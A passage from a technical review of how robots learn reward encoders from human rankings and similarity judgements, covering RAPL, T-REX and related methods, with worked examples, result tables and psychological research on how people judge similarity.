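The itch-scratching task is the most relevant to training an encoder. Scratching means touching the right spot, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect scratching, yet it failed even with perfect labels and no distractors. When Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply. This supports learning features separately before the reward, but they supplied the feature by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that human answers could have taught it.

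Two attempted repairs failed. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made its behaviour worse. In the second repair, Tien and colleagues spent 50 rounds adding labelled trajectories from the robot's latest behaviour and retraining, but the robot still performed poorly.

### Choosing what to rank

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* had more success by choosing carefully which trajectories to rank. In some of its simulated grid worlds, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that go straight to the goal stop there, so calm water predicts success. If the learned reward is based on calm water, an agent can earn it by standing still anywhere.

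The proposed method, IMPEC, keeps one complete ranking of trajectories. At each step it picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward, then places it by asking the user to compare it with trajectories already in the list. If the user is consistent, ranking twelve trajectories by binary search takes at most 33 questions and gives the order of all 66 pairs. However, one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and make several pairs wrong. In a world with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training, mostly because IMPEC learned the wrong goal less often. The statistical evidence is modest, with five runs per task.

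### Giving the encoder other things to predict

A different remedy is to stop relying on rankings alone to train the encoder. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, worried that an encoder trained on a few rankings would fit those rankings and miss features that matter elsewhere. They kept T-REX's ranking loss and added four self-supervised objectives, for which the recordings themselves supply the answers. From the embeddings, the network had to predict

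- the action taken between two consecutive frames,
- what happens after a given action,
- how much time separates two frames, and
- the original image.

The encoder can solve the first objective by attending to whatever the player controls, while the third requires some measure of long-term progress. On Atari games, training on the rankings and these objectives together worked better than training on either alone.

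The extra objectives protect the encoder against losing features, but do little to make it discard distractors. To reconstruct an image of a red mug, for example, the embedding has to keep the mug's color even if color is irrelevant to the task. The objectives also left at least one shortcut in place. In the game Beam Rider, better recordings were also longer, and the learned reward gave an average of 102.5 to an agent that did nothing until the game timed out, compared with 57.6 for the best of four agents that played.

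Brown and colleagues detected the problem because they had frozen the encoder and sampled many sets of reward weights that fitted the rankings. Across these sets, the 5th percentile of the idle agent's scores was about −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best player. In Breakout, ranking two more recordings, one of an idle agent and one of a good player, made the idle agent's average score negative. So an encoder that keeps too much information can still be useful if someone notices the shortcut and provides a ranking that contradicts it.

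### Pooling rankings from many users

The last remedy uses the fact that users want different things but often care about the same features. Each user $u$ gets a separate reward function $R_u$, and all of them share one encoder. Training minimises the total loss over everyone's answers,

$$L=-\sum_u\sum_{(\tau_+,\tau_-)\in D_u}\log\frac{e^{R_u(\phi(\tau_+))}}{e^{R_u(\phi(\tau_+))}+e^{R_u(\phi(\tau_-))}},$$

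where $D_u$ is the set of pairs from user $u$. When a new user arrives, the robot keeps the encoder as a starting point and learns a new $R_u$.

The separate reward functions are essential. If one user wants the mug low and another wants it high, their answers cancel out in a shared reward, and the encoder learns nothing about height. With a reward function for each user, both sets of answers make the encoder more sensitive to height.

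If each reward is a weighted sum, a user's answers push embeddings only along that user's own weights, so $K$ users can teach the encoder at most $K$ directions, and fewer if their preferences overlap. The low-mug user and the high-mug user have opposite weights on the same feature, and neither teaches the encoder anything about the laptop. Adding a third user who cares about the laptop would teach it more than adding ten who care only about height.

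Pooling also weakens the effect of coincidences that differ between users. This may require more than two reward functions, though, because pooling two tasks did not improve picking accuracy in the cube experiment.

Meta-learning has a similar aim, but it trains the network's initial weights specifically so that a few answers from a new user are enough to adapt them. Bobu and colleagues cite evidence that pooled training followed by fine-tuning is more stable and scales better. They object to both methods because the robot needs answers from many users or tasks before it meets the new one.

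## Turning rankings into similarity constraints

Like T-REX, RAPL starts from rankings of recorded behaviours, but it uses them only to train the encoder. Tian and colleagues found that a network predicting the reward directly from images needed more rankings than they could expect users to give. RAPL therefore scores a robot's video by how closely it matches a video of good behaviour, instead of learning a reward function. This works only if the encoder places videos close together when they are alike in the ways the user cares about, so the encoder has to learn that kind of similarity from the rankings.

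### One inequality from each ranking

On the favourite-mug day, the user ranked the three mug videos 1, 2, 3. RAPL takes the best video as the anchor and assumes that the second-best is closer to it than the worst:

$$d(1,2)<d(1,3).$$

The similarity answer "1 and 2 are the most alike" also gave this inequality, as well as $d(1,2)<d(2,3)$. On the day of the steaming meal, the order reverses, so video 3 becomes the anchor and the constraint is $d(3,2)<d(3,1)$. An encoder that places video 2 between the other two satisfies both days' constraints.

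To train on such inequalities, Tian and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with negative distances as the scores. If the user ranks three videos $i$, $j$, $k$, the model's probability that $j$ is closer to the anchor than $k$ is

$$P=\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

Training raises this probability by pulling the second-best video towards the anchor and pushing the worst one away.

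Each video is a series of frame embeddings, and optimal transport provides the distance between two such series. Imagine that each of the $T$ frames in one video holds $1/T$ of a pile of sand and that each frame in the other video has room for $1/T$. Moving sand from frame $t$ to frame $t'$ costs $c_{t,t'}$ per unit, which is the distance between the two frames' embeddings. A plan $\mu$ lists how much sand goes from each frame to each frame of the other video, and the distance between the videos is the cost of the cheapest plan:

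$$d=\min_{\mu}\sum_{t,t'}c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}.$$

Suppose each video has two frames. The distance is 0.1 between the first frames, 0.2 between the second frames, and 0.9 and 0.8 for the two crosswise pairs. The matching with the smallest total distance keeps the frames in order, so the distance between the videos is half of 0.1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.15.

Tian and colleagues' 2024 paper has a minus sign in front of this sum. With the minus signs in the exponents above, it would make the more distant video more probable, so $d$ must be positive for the method to work as described.

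The optimal transport plan ignores when a frame occurs, so a video of a robot lifting a mug is at distance zero from the same video played backwards. Averaging frames had the same problem. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* that methods based on optimal transport often lose track of temporal order in long robot tasks. They use a score that is high only if the robot has passed through the expert's frames in sequence.

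### When the second-best video is also the more similar one

*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) describes a model of preference under which RAPL's inequality is correct. In this ideal point model, each user has an ideal combination of features and likes an item more the closer it is to that ideal. If the anchor is the ideal, ranking the other two videos by preference is the same as ranking them by distance from the anchor.

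The inequality also holds when a single feature decides the ranking and less of it is always better, as with a mug that should stay low. With two features it can fail. Suppose the reward is $f_1+f_2$ and the user ranks these three trajectories:

| Trajectory | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Reward | Distance from $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| $j$ | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6.4 |
| $k$ | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.4 |

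RAPL would train the encoder to put $j$ closer to $i$ than $k$ is, although $k$ is more than four times closer to $i$. If asked which two are most alike, a user would presumably choose $i$ and $k$.

A ranking can produce a wrong similarity constraint even with only one feature, if the user's ideal value is in the middle of the range. A user who wants the mug at 20 cm would rank heights of 18, 23 and 16 cm in that order, but 18 is closer to 16 than to 23.

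How often the inequality holds depends on the videos. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary independently and follow bell curves of the same width, the second-best of three random trajectories is closer to the best than the worst is in about 77% of cases. Each additional feature that varies this way moves the figure closer to 50%, because differences that don't affect the reward make up more of the distance.

The encoder can still satisfy the constraint in the table by discarding some information. If it output only $f_1+f_2$, $j$ would be at a distance of 1 from $i$ and $k$ at a distance of 2. More generally, if each trajectory's single embedding were just the user's reward, every consistent ranking would satisfy RAPL's inequality, because the second-best reward is always closer to the best than the worst one is. With $f_1+f_2$ as the reward, $(9,0)$ and $(4,5)$ would have the same embedding. This would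 not affect the user who gave the rankings, but it would make the encoder much less useful to a user who cares only about $f_1$.

Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks suit the ideal point model fairly well. In their grouping task, a robot should push two objects to a goal and keep them together. The reward at each moment is minus the sum of two distances, one from the goal to the farther object and one between the objects. The ideal point is therefore zero for both distances, and the reward falls steadily as either distance grows.

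However, the anchor is only the best of three videos and usually not the ideal. Tian and colleagues drew triplets at random from videos whose rewards were spread roughly evenly, so the best video would be less than 79% of the way up the reward range in about half of the triplets. The inequality can then fail even in the grouping task. For example, if the best video has distances of 5 cm and 5 cm, the second 15 cm and 0 cm, and the third 10 cm and 10 cm, the third is closer to the best than the second is.

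Another option is to estimate the user's ideal instead of using the best available video in its place. Xu and Davenport do this from ordinary pairwise preferences, while also learning how much each feature counts towards distance. But *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) points out that locating one user's ideal is impossible if the number of comparisons grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, even when the right distance is known. It instead learns one distance from many users, each with a separate ideal. RAPL avoids estimating the ideal, but some of its inequalities are wrong as a result.

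### Where the direction comes from

Flipping a map leaves its distances unchanged, so an encoder trained only on distances can place videos 1 and 2 close together without containing any sign that video 1 was the best. RAPL needs at least one video of preferred behaviour to supply this. Each frame $o_t$ of the robot's video earns

$$r(o_t)=-\sum_{t'}c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^+_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'},$$

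where $o^+$ is the preferred video and $\mu^*$ is the cheapest plan between the two. In simulation, Tian and colleagues gave the robot ten expert demonstrations and compared each attempt with whichever was closest.

This reward is never above zero, and a robot reaches zero by matching the expert exactly. T-REX could learn to perform better than its best demonstration, but a RAPL robot earns no extra reward for behaving better than its demonstrations. However, the robot can use the trained encoder without the dozens of extra preference queries that SIRL needs for each new reward.

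Unlike RAPL, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains its encoder without preference labels, using recorded states and actions from all users. It then freezes this shared encoder and uses the labels to fit a separate reward for each cluster of users. The argument for this is that each user gives only a few, noisy labels. But the encoder then lacks the human guidance that RAPL's rankings are meant to provide about which details are distractors.

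### Results with simulated users

Tian and colleagues started with ResNet-18, an image network already trained to classify photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers. They trained only this layer, using 150 rankings that a program produced from a known reward function. The encoder could therefore recombine the features ResNet-18 already extracted, but it couldn't learn to detect new ones. They also trained only the last layer of the direct reward predictor, using the same rankings.

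The robot's policy received true positions instead of images during these tests, so that only the reward depended on the camera. The success rates below therefore measure how good each reward was, not how well a robot can act from images.

In a two-dimensional toy world, RAPL did about as well as the true reward, succeeding roughly 80% of the time when the robot had to avoid a forbidden zone and 60% when it had to group objects. On example videos, direct reward prediction was nearly as good as RAPL. The two came apart in a more realistic simulation with a Franka robot arm:

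| Task and measure | RAPL | Direct reward prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping, success | about 70% | no more than about 10% |
| Grouping, rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Clutter, success | about 65% | no more than about 10% |
| Clutter, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Grouping with another robot arm, rank correlation | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The rank correlations compare how the learned and true rewards rise and fall during a video, averaged over 100 videos. The learned reward with a correlation of only 0.59 had a success rate close to that of the true reward, while the one with 0.38 failed almost completely. The success rates are more informative than these averages, which don't show whether a reward ranks whole videos correctly or how it scores unusual behaviour that a robot may discover while optimising it.

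RAPL also worked with fewer rankings, though its success rate fell from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the direct predictor's rankings to 300 improved its performance only slightly. In the last row of the table, the encoder learned from videos of the Franka arm and then scored a Kuka arm, which looks different. A robot trained with the resulting reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward. This suggests the encoder tracked the objects more than the arm.

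The attention maps are consistent with this result. The direct predictor's map highlighted the arm and background, while RAPL's highlighted the objects, the places where the arm touched them and the goal. Tian and colleagues made these maps by applying the last layer at each image location and averaging its 32 outputs. A patch that raises one output and lowers another can look unimportant because the effects cancel, so the maps are only weak evidence that the encoder does not use part of an image.

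Clutter is the simulated task that comes closest to testing whether an encoder can ignore a distractor. The table held red, green and blue objects, and the simulated user wanted the arm to push the rectangular blocks together and leave the cubes alone, whatever their colour. RAPL succeeded 65% of the time, which shows that its encoder could pick out shape reasonably well among varied colours. But Tian and colleagues did not tie colour to shape in training and then swap the colours, as Hwang and colleagues did in the cube experiment. Converting rankings into inequalities would not remove a link like that from the training data.

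### What the simulation does not separate

RAPL differs from direct reward prediction in two ways. It trains the encoder with a different objective, and it scores behaviour by comparison with ten expert demonstrations that the direct predictor never receives. Tian and colleagues also gave other encoders the same kind of demonstration-based reward, which helps to separate the two effects in the grouping task:

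| Encoder | Success when matching demonstrations | Success with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs or first-person video | no more than about 10% | not tested |
| Trained to line up the stages of 500 demonstrations | no more than about 10% | not tested |
| Trained by direct reward prediction | not tested | no more than about 10% |
| Trained by RAPL | about 70% | not tested |

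The first two rows show that demonstrations and optimal transport are not enough by themselves, and that the rankings were important to RAPL's encoder. The third row's test, which is missing, would use an encoder trained by direct reward prediction and score behaviour by matching demonstrations. If that encoder also reached 70%, most of RAPL's advantage would come from how it scores behaviour rather than from turning rankings into similarity constraints.

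In some settings, demonstrations can fully replace human rankings. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) ranks generated movements by their optimal transport distance to an expert's movement in the same scene, with no human annotation. The ten demonstrations in RAPL's tests therefore provide substantial information about what the user wants, and a fair count of the user's effort would include them.

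Tian and colleagues also never asked anyone which videos were alike. Their results show that an encoder trained on the inferred inequalities can support a good reward, but they don't show that people would agree with those inequalities. Researchers could measure how often the inference is wrong by showing people the same triplets and asking whether the second-best or the worst video looks more like the best one.

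### Twenty rankings from a person

The 2024 paper adds tests with a real Franka arm and real rankings. In three tasks, the user wanted the robot to

- pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside,
- lift a bag of chips by the edge so as not to crush them, and
- pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

For each task, Tian and colleagues trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of both good and bad ways to do it. The user then ranked videos of that policy 20 times. RAPL trained on those 20 rankings and produced 200 synthetic ones, which was faster than collecting 200 from a person, a process that took about a day. Direct preference optimization then made the policy more likely to produce the higher-ranked motions, without using a simulator.

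The user judged each resulting policy in 15 arrangements of the objects. The scores give the share of runs in which the robot behaved as the user wanted:

| Source of the rankings for the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
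| Direct reward prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoder trained on the stages of demonstrations | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With the same 20 rankings, RAPL produced the wanted behaviour in about 30 of 45 runs, while direct reward prediction did so in about 12, no better than the original policy. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. RAPL's lead over direct prediction from 60 rankings is about seven runs in 45, which could well be chance. The uncertainty is wide for a single task, where 12 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to 93%.

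RAPL also scored higher than the method that used 100 human rankings on the cup and chips tasks, but only by one or two runs in each. RAPL's policy had twice as many rankings to learn from, although most of the information in them came from 20 answers. On the chips task, the encoder trained on the stages of demonstrations scored within one or two runs of RAPL without using any human rankings.

The same user gave the rankings and graded the runs, and Tian and colleagues do not report hiding from that user which method produced each run. Still, the tests show that RAPL can work with a real person's answers and real camera images, which the 2023 paper had left to future work. They don't show how results vary between users, and none of the three tasks involves reusing an encoder for a user with different preferences.

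### Using similarity to spread a few preferences

More recent work has tried to reduce the number of human answers needed without adapting the encoder. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen network, trained on videos of everyday human activities, that embeds a whole clip at once. Its method, VOTP, starts with about ten preference answers and uses optimal transport to match thousands of unlabelled clips to the labelled ones. It then infers preferences from similarity, the reverse of what RAPL does. If one clip matches a preferred clip and another matches its rejected partner, VOTP labels the first clip "preferred".

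In four simulated manipulation tasks with ten synthetic answers each, VOTP succeeded in 67.6% of attempts on average, compared with 31.0% for a reward trained on the ten answers alone. Correct labels for all the clips raised success to 80.1%. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures and background of the unlabelled videos in two of the tasks. Average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% without the changes. The reward and the policy both used states in these simulations, so the changes could lower success only by causing wrong labels.

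In tests on a physical arm, a person gave five answers for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. With VOTP, the arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven. When the reward was trained on those answers alone, the arm succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task.

These results seem to conflict with the failure of every off-the-shelf encoder that Tian and colleagues tried. One difference is that VOTP's encoder processes motion as well as single frames, and video encoders generally did better than image encoders in Luu and colleagues' comparison. The tasks also differ. Opening a drawer or lifting a banana is mostly about whether the robot succeeds, and a generic encoder may capture success much better than it captures whether two blocks move together or how far a mug stays from a laptop. Luu and colleagues did not compare VOTP with RAPL, so it is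 unclear whether a better video encoder would make RAPL's rankings unnecessary for more personal preferences, like those about the blocks and the mug.

The ordered-progress method of Luu, Ton and colleagues uses no human answers. Given two clips, it labels the one that makes more progress through an expert demonstration as better. To avoid penalising a valid alternative approach, it compares each clip with several demonstrations and keeps the highest score. The user's wishes affect the labels only through the choice of demonstrations, so if all of them happen to use a red mug, the robot can't learn from the labels that the colour doesn't matter.

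## What each answer reveals about which features matter

A robot can learn to ignore a mug's colour only if the user's answers contain evidence that colour doesn't matter. Training methods differ in how well they use that evidence, but none can make up for its absence. Similarity answers and rankings provide different evidence, even when they are about the same three videos.

### Counting the possible answers

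If a question has $n$ equally likely answers, each answer carries $\log_2 n$ bits of information. A preference query has two possible answers, so each carries 1 bit. A similarity query about three videos has three possible answers (1.58 bits), and a full ranking of them has six (2.58 bits). These are upper limits on what the robot can learn from one answer. If someone ranks the videos at random, the answers are unpredictable, but the robot learns nothing from them.

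The six possible rankings of three videos form three pairs, each an order and its reverse. From a ranking, the robot learns which video belongs in the middle (1.58 bits) and which end is good (1 bit). From a similarity answer, it learns which video is the odd one out but not which end is good, so it gets one bit less.

Similarity answers and rankings give slightly overlapping information. If the videos differ only in the mug's height, the middle video can't be the odd one out, because it is closer to each of the other two than they are to each other. A ranking then leaves only two possible similarity answers, so asking the similarity question as well adds at most 1 bit. When several features vary, the second-best video can be the odd one out, so there is less overlap.

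Suppose a scene has ten visible properties and any combination of them might matter. Identifying the right one of the 1,024 combinations takes at least ten preference answers, seven similarity answers or four rankings. These minimums assume that every answer can give information about every property, but rankings from a single task can give information about only some of them.

### One task reveals one direction

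Let $f(\tau)$ be the list of a trajectory's features, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $w\cdot f(\tau)$. A user who prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is saying that

$$w\cdot\big(f(\tau_1)-f(\tau_2)\big)>0.$$

Each answer gives an inequality that places $w$ on one side of a plane through the origin. With enough varied and consistent answers, the possible directions of $w$ narrow toward one. The answers can't determine the length of $w$, because doubling all the weights wouldn't change any of them. A ranking provides only the same kind of information, since it is a set of these inequalities.

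Consider four videos in which the features vary separately:

| Video | Height above table | Distance from laptop | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 60 cm | red |
| B | 10 cm | 20 cm | red |
| C | 10 cm | 60 cm | blue |
| D | 30 cm | 60 cm | red |

On a day when the user only wants the mug kept low, the weights on height, laptop distance and redness are $(-1,0,0)$. Videos A, B and C tie, and D comes last. Neither moving the mug 40 cm closer to the laptop nor painting it blue changes the ranking. Because laptop distance and colour both have zero weight, no further ranking from that day can distinguish between them. An encoder that outputs only the height fits every answer from that day.

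RAPL is more likely than an ordinary ranking loss to remove distance to the laptop from the encoder, because its embedding distances also include directions that the reward doesn't use. If only height decides the rankings, differences in distance to the laptop add noise to the embedding distances, and training can make the predicted rankings more accurate by shrinking those differences. RAPL can learn to ignore colour in this way, but it would also learn to ignore the laptop.

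Rankings from several tasks can add directions, just as rankings from several users can. Here are possible weights for four days, the last of them based on a scenario from the SIRL user study:

| Situation | Height | Laptop distance | Redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite mug | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steaming meal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full mug | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty mug, smoke in the kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The weights from the first two days lie on the same line, and those for the full mug add a new direction, laptop distance. The fourth day adds no new direction, because its weights are those of the steaming meal minus those of the full mug. After four days, the rankings show that the encoder needs height and laptop distance. They don't yet show that it needs colour, but the robot can't discard colour, since the user might care about it for the first time in the next task.

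### When one user's preferences reveal more

The limit of one direction per task depends on the reward being a weighted sum. In the ideal point model, a user whose ideal is $u$ prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$(x-u)^{\top}M(x-u)<(y-u)^{\top}M(y-u).$$

The matrix $M$ describes how much each feature counts towards distance. One user's preferences can reveal all of $M$, up to a constant factor as Xu and Davenport note, because the user likes an option less as it moves away from their ideal in either direction along any feature that counts.

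This takes many answers. With six features, $M$ contains 21 different numbers and $u$ another six. *One for All* (2022) shows that, with $d$ features, the number of comparisons needed per user falls from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$ if many users share the same $M$ and differ only in their ideals. Finding each user's ideal takes about that many anyway. With fewer than $d$ comparisons per user, according to *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, it is generally impossible to learn anything about $M$, no matter how many users there are. The paper gets around this by using groups of items that vary in only a few directions, learning the part of $M$ for each group, and then combining the parts. A robot could similarly show one batch of videos in which only height and colour vary and another in which only laptop distance and speed vary.

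When the user doesn't care about the laptop, the entries of $M$ for laptop distance are still zero, just like those for colour. The shared model suits users who have different ideals but the same $M$, such as one who wants the mug high and one who wants it low, but it doesn't suit a user who stops caring about the laptop, because that changes $M$.

### How a similarity answer can cover every task

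Suppose people judge similarity by adding up the squared differences in each feature $k$, with a weight $m_k$ that can't be negative:

$$d(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\sum_k m_k\big(f_k(\tau_1)-f_k(\tau_2)\big)^2.$$

A user who answers a similarity query with all their tasks in mind gives positive weight to both height and laptop distance, whatever they want that day. Bobu and colleagues see this as the main advantage of similarity queries. A reward for one task may ignore a feature that matters in another, but a person comparing behaviours can draw on a more general idea of what matters.

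Videos A, B and C show the difference. On the day when only height counted, they tied. Now ask which two are most alike. With laptop distance in tens of centimetres and colour as 1 or 0, the squared distances are

$$d(A,B)=16\,m_{\text{laptop}},\qquad d(A,C)=m_{\text{colour}},\qquad d(B,C)=16\,m_{\text{laptop}}+m_{\text{colour}}.$$

If the user picks A and C, which show mugs of different colours, the robot learns that $m_{\text{colour}}<16\,m_{\text{laptop}}$. This one answer separates laptop distance from colour, which no number of rankings from that day could do. If the user picks A and B, colour counts for more than 40 cm of distance from the laptop. Picking B and C doesn't fit any choice of weights, because those two videos differ in both respects. That answer would suggest that the user made a mistake or that the videos differ in a way the table leaves out.

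Similarity answers also depend on how much each feature counts relative to the others. If one video differs from A by 10 cm in height and another by 10 cm in laptop distance, the user has to decide which change is bigger, and the right answer may depend on the task. Some participants in the SIRL study said they struggled with this, and Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity answers may therefore depend partly on preferences. The exact ratio of the weights matters little to the robot, because the reward function can rescale the features later, but a very small weight is riskier. Xu and Davenport warn that when some directions count for little, their method may leave them out of the matrix it estimates. An encoder could likewise lose laptop distance if people treat it as minor whenever they compare videos.

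### Showing that a feature doesn't matter

The answer "A and C" puts only a loose limit on colour, but closer comparisons tighten it, as they did for the two-weight encoder. If B's mug passes 50 cm from the laptop instead of 20, the same answer implies that $m_{\text{colour}}<m_{\text{laptop}}$, and at 55 cm it implies that $m_{\text{colour}}<0.25\,m_{\text{laptop}}$. Halving the difference in distance divides the limit by four. The limit never reaches zero, and it stops tightening when people can no longer see the difference. A small limit is usually good enough for an encoder, because a feature with a tiny weight has hardly any effect on the embedding.

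A preference query can test colour more directly. Videos A and C differ only in colour, so a user who doesn't care about colour has no reason to choose either. But an ordinary preference query requires a choice, so the user has to pick at random. Five random picks will all favour the same colour one time in 16, which would look to the robot like a perfect preference for, say, red. The query therefore needs a "no preference" option, which also raises its maximum information to 1.58 bits.

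In the Bradley–Terry model, the robot can treat "no preference" as half an answer for each trajectory. If the model gives trajectory A a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss gradient with respect to A's lead in score is $0.73-0.5=0.23$, so training brings the two scores closer together. Forced answers have the same effect on average, but any single one may push the scores further apart.

Without a third option, the robot can show the user two pairs of mugs that differ slightly in height. The first pair has a red mug at 10 cm and a blue one at 11 cm, and the second swaps the colours. A user who wants mugs low and picks the lower one both times shows that colour matters less to them than 1 cm of height.

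All these preference answers have the same weakness as rankings. On the day when only height counts, the user would also say "no preference" about A and B, which differ only in how close the mug comes to the laptop. The robot can't tell whether that distance never matters to the user or just doesn't matter that day. It can distinguish the two cases from a similarity answer if the user has all their tasks in mind.

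Useful triplets are also easier to get than useful pairs of videos. If red and blue mugs are equally common, three-quarters of random triplets contain both colours, and the user's grouping then often provides information about whether colour matters. Two random videos almost never match in everything except colour, so someone has to record or simulate such pairs deliberately.

Neither query works if colour and height always vary together. Suppose that redness goes up by a fixed amount $k$ for every unit of height. Two videos that differ by $\Delta h$ in height then have a squared distance of

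$$(m_{\text{height}}+k^2m_{\text{colour}})\,\Delta h^2,$$

and their rewards differ by $(w_{\text{height}}+k\,w_{\text{colour}})\,\Delta h$. Similarity answers can reveal only the first sum and preferences only the second. Nobody can work out from a sum how much each part contributed, so more answers don't help. A near-perfect coincidence of this kind misled the feeding reward that Tien and colleagues studied.

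The robot can learn to distinguish colour from height only from videos that break the pattern between them. If 5% of the videos do, about 14% of random triplets and 10% of random pairs contain at least one. It would be better to show these videos much more often than random sampling would.

### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers and psychologists have doubted for decades that people have fixed weights like the $m_k$ we have assumed so far. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) takes up an argument that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made in 1972. Goodman argued that any two things have countless properties in common, so "A is similar to B" means nothing until someone says in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them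 and where they are going. Someone who watches three videos of a household robot without ever having used one is like the bystander, and may well group the mugs by colour.

There is good evidence that context changes which features people count when they judge similarity. Medin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike when the context was pets. They also cite research in which beginners sorted physics problems by surface features and experts sorted them by underlying principles. Similarly, a user who has lived with a robot for a year may sort its movements differently from a new user.

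Medin and colleagues also found that people see different features in the same thing depending on what is next to it. They asked 24 students to list what two drawings had in common and how they differed. In 17 sets, one drawing could be seen in two mutually exclusive ways, such as having three prongs or four. An average of 15.75 descriptions per set fit the drawing beside it, and 4.86 contradicted it. A mug at 20 cm may likewise seem low next to one at 40 cm and high next to one at 5 cm.

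The result reversed for four sets in the same experiment that had clear-cut features. Students mentioned a feature more often when it set the two drawings apart than when both had it. This suggests a problem with the diagnostic triplet above. Making the videos nearly identical except for one blue mug isolates the effect of colour, but may also make colour the first thing people notice. The way the robot asked the question would then lead it to conclude that colour matters. Four sets of drawings are thin evidence, but it would be sensible to mix such triplets with others in which much more varies.

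### Whether the third video changes the criterion

A triplet loss assumes that the distance between two videos is the same whichever third video appears with them. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that such distances aren't fixed. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria:

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
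| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky proposed that people first sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to whatever separates the groups. With Poland in the set, the natural division was political and put Austria with Sweden, while with Norway instead, it was geographical and put Austria with Hungary. The average shift across 20 pairs of sets was 9 percentage points. By the same reasoning, colour would hardly count in a triplet of three red mugs but would start to count if one of them were blue.

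Medin and colleagues had raised a simpler explanation, though. Suppose half the people find Austria most like the Scandinavian countries and half find it most like its eastern neighbours. With Norway in the set, the first group splits its votes between Norway and Sweden, so Sweden's share falls although nobody has changed their mind. In Tversky's figures, Sweden and Norway together received 40%, not far below the 49% Sweden received when it was the only Scandinavian option.

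*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested this in four preregistered studies, two with drawings of faces and two with countries. When people chose one option, the average shift was 4.75%, about half of what Tversky had found with countries. People then ranked all the options by similarity, which removes the effect of split votes. The combined effect on the rankings was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25, and only one of the four studies still showed a clear shift. A later model, in *Diagnosticity*, predicts the effect only under certain conditions and a reversal under others, so the effect may exist in some settings. But there is little reason to expect the third video alone to change most people's criterion. The snake and the raccoon are a bigger problem, because split votes don't explain why a stated context makes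 two animals seem more alike.

### Building the context into the model

Born and colleagues tried giving the model the context. Their data came from people who saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each answer into six odd-one-out triplets, each containing the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones, with the central photograph as the context. One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context paired the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles. With a photograph of a deer as the context, people left out the canoe, because the other two photographs contain animals.

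The model starts with embeddings from an existing image network. A small added network turns the context photograph into a matrix $A_c$, and the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ is $\tilde{x}_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde{x}_j$, where $\tilde{x}$ is an adjusted embedding. The matrix stretches some directions of the map and shrinks others, so a deer can make "contains an animal" count for more. Born and colleagues trained on about a million triplets and tested on 125,710 others, starting from six versions of the image networks. These are the results for the best and the worst of them, where guessing would give 33.3%:

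| Starting network | Unchanged | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, already adjusted to human judgements | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| ViT, original version | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Across all six, adding the context raised accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over a model trained without it. In the original task, however, people chose the two photographs most like a central one. They didn't compare the three photographs of a triplet with one another, so the conversion assumes that the two they chose are also like each other, much as RAPL infers similarity from a ranking. The central photograph therefore determined the answers by design, and a model that isn't given it is at an obvious disadvantage. The gain shows that a fixed map misses a good deal when the question changes between trials, but not how much people's answers would vary if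 the question stayed the same.

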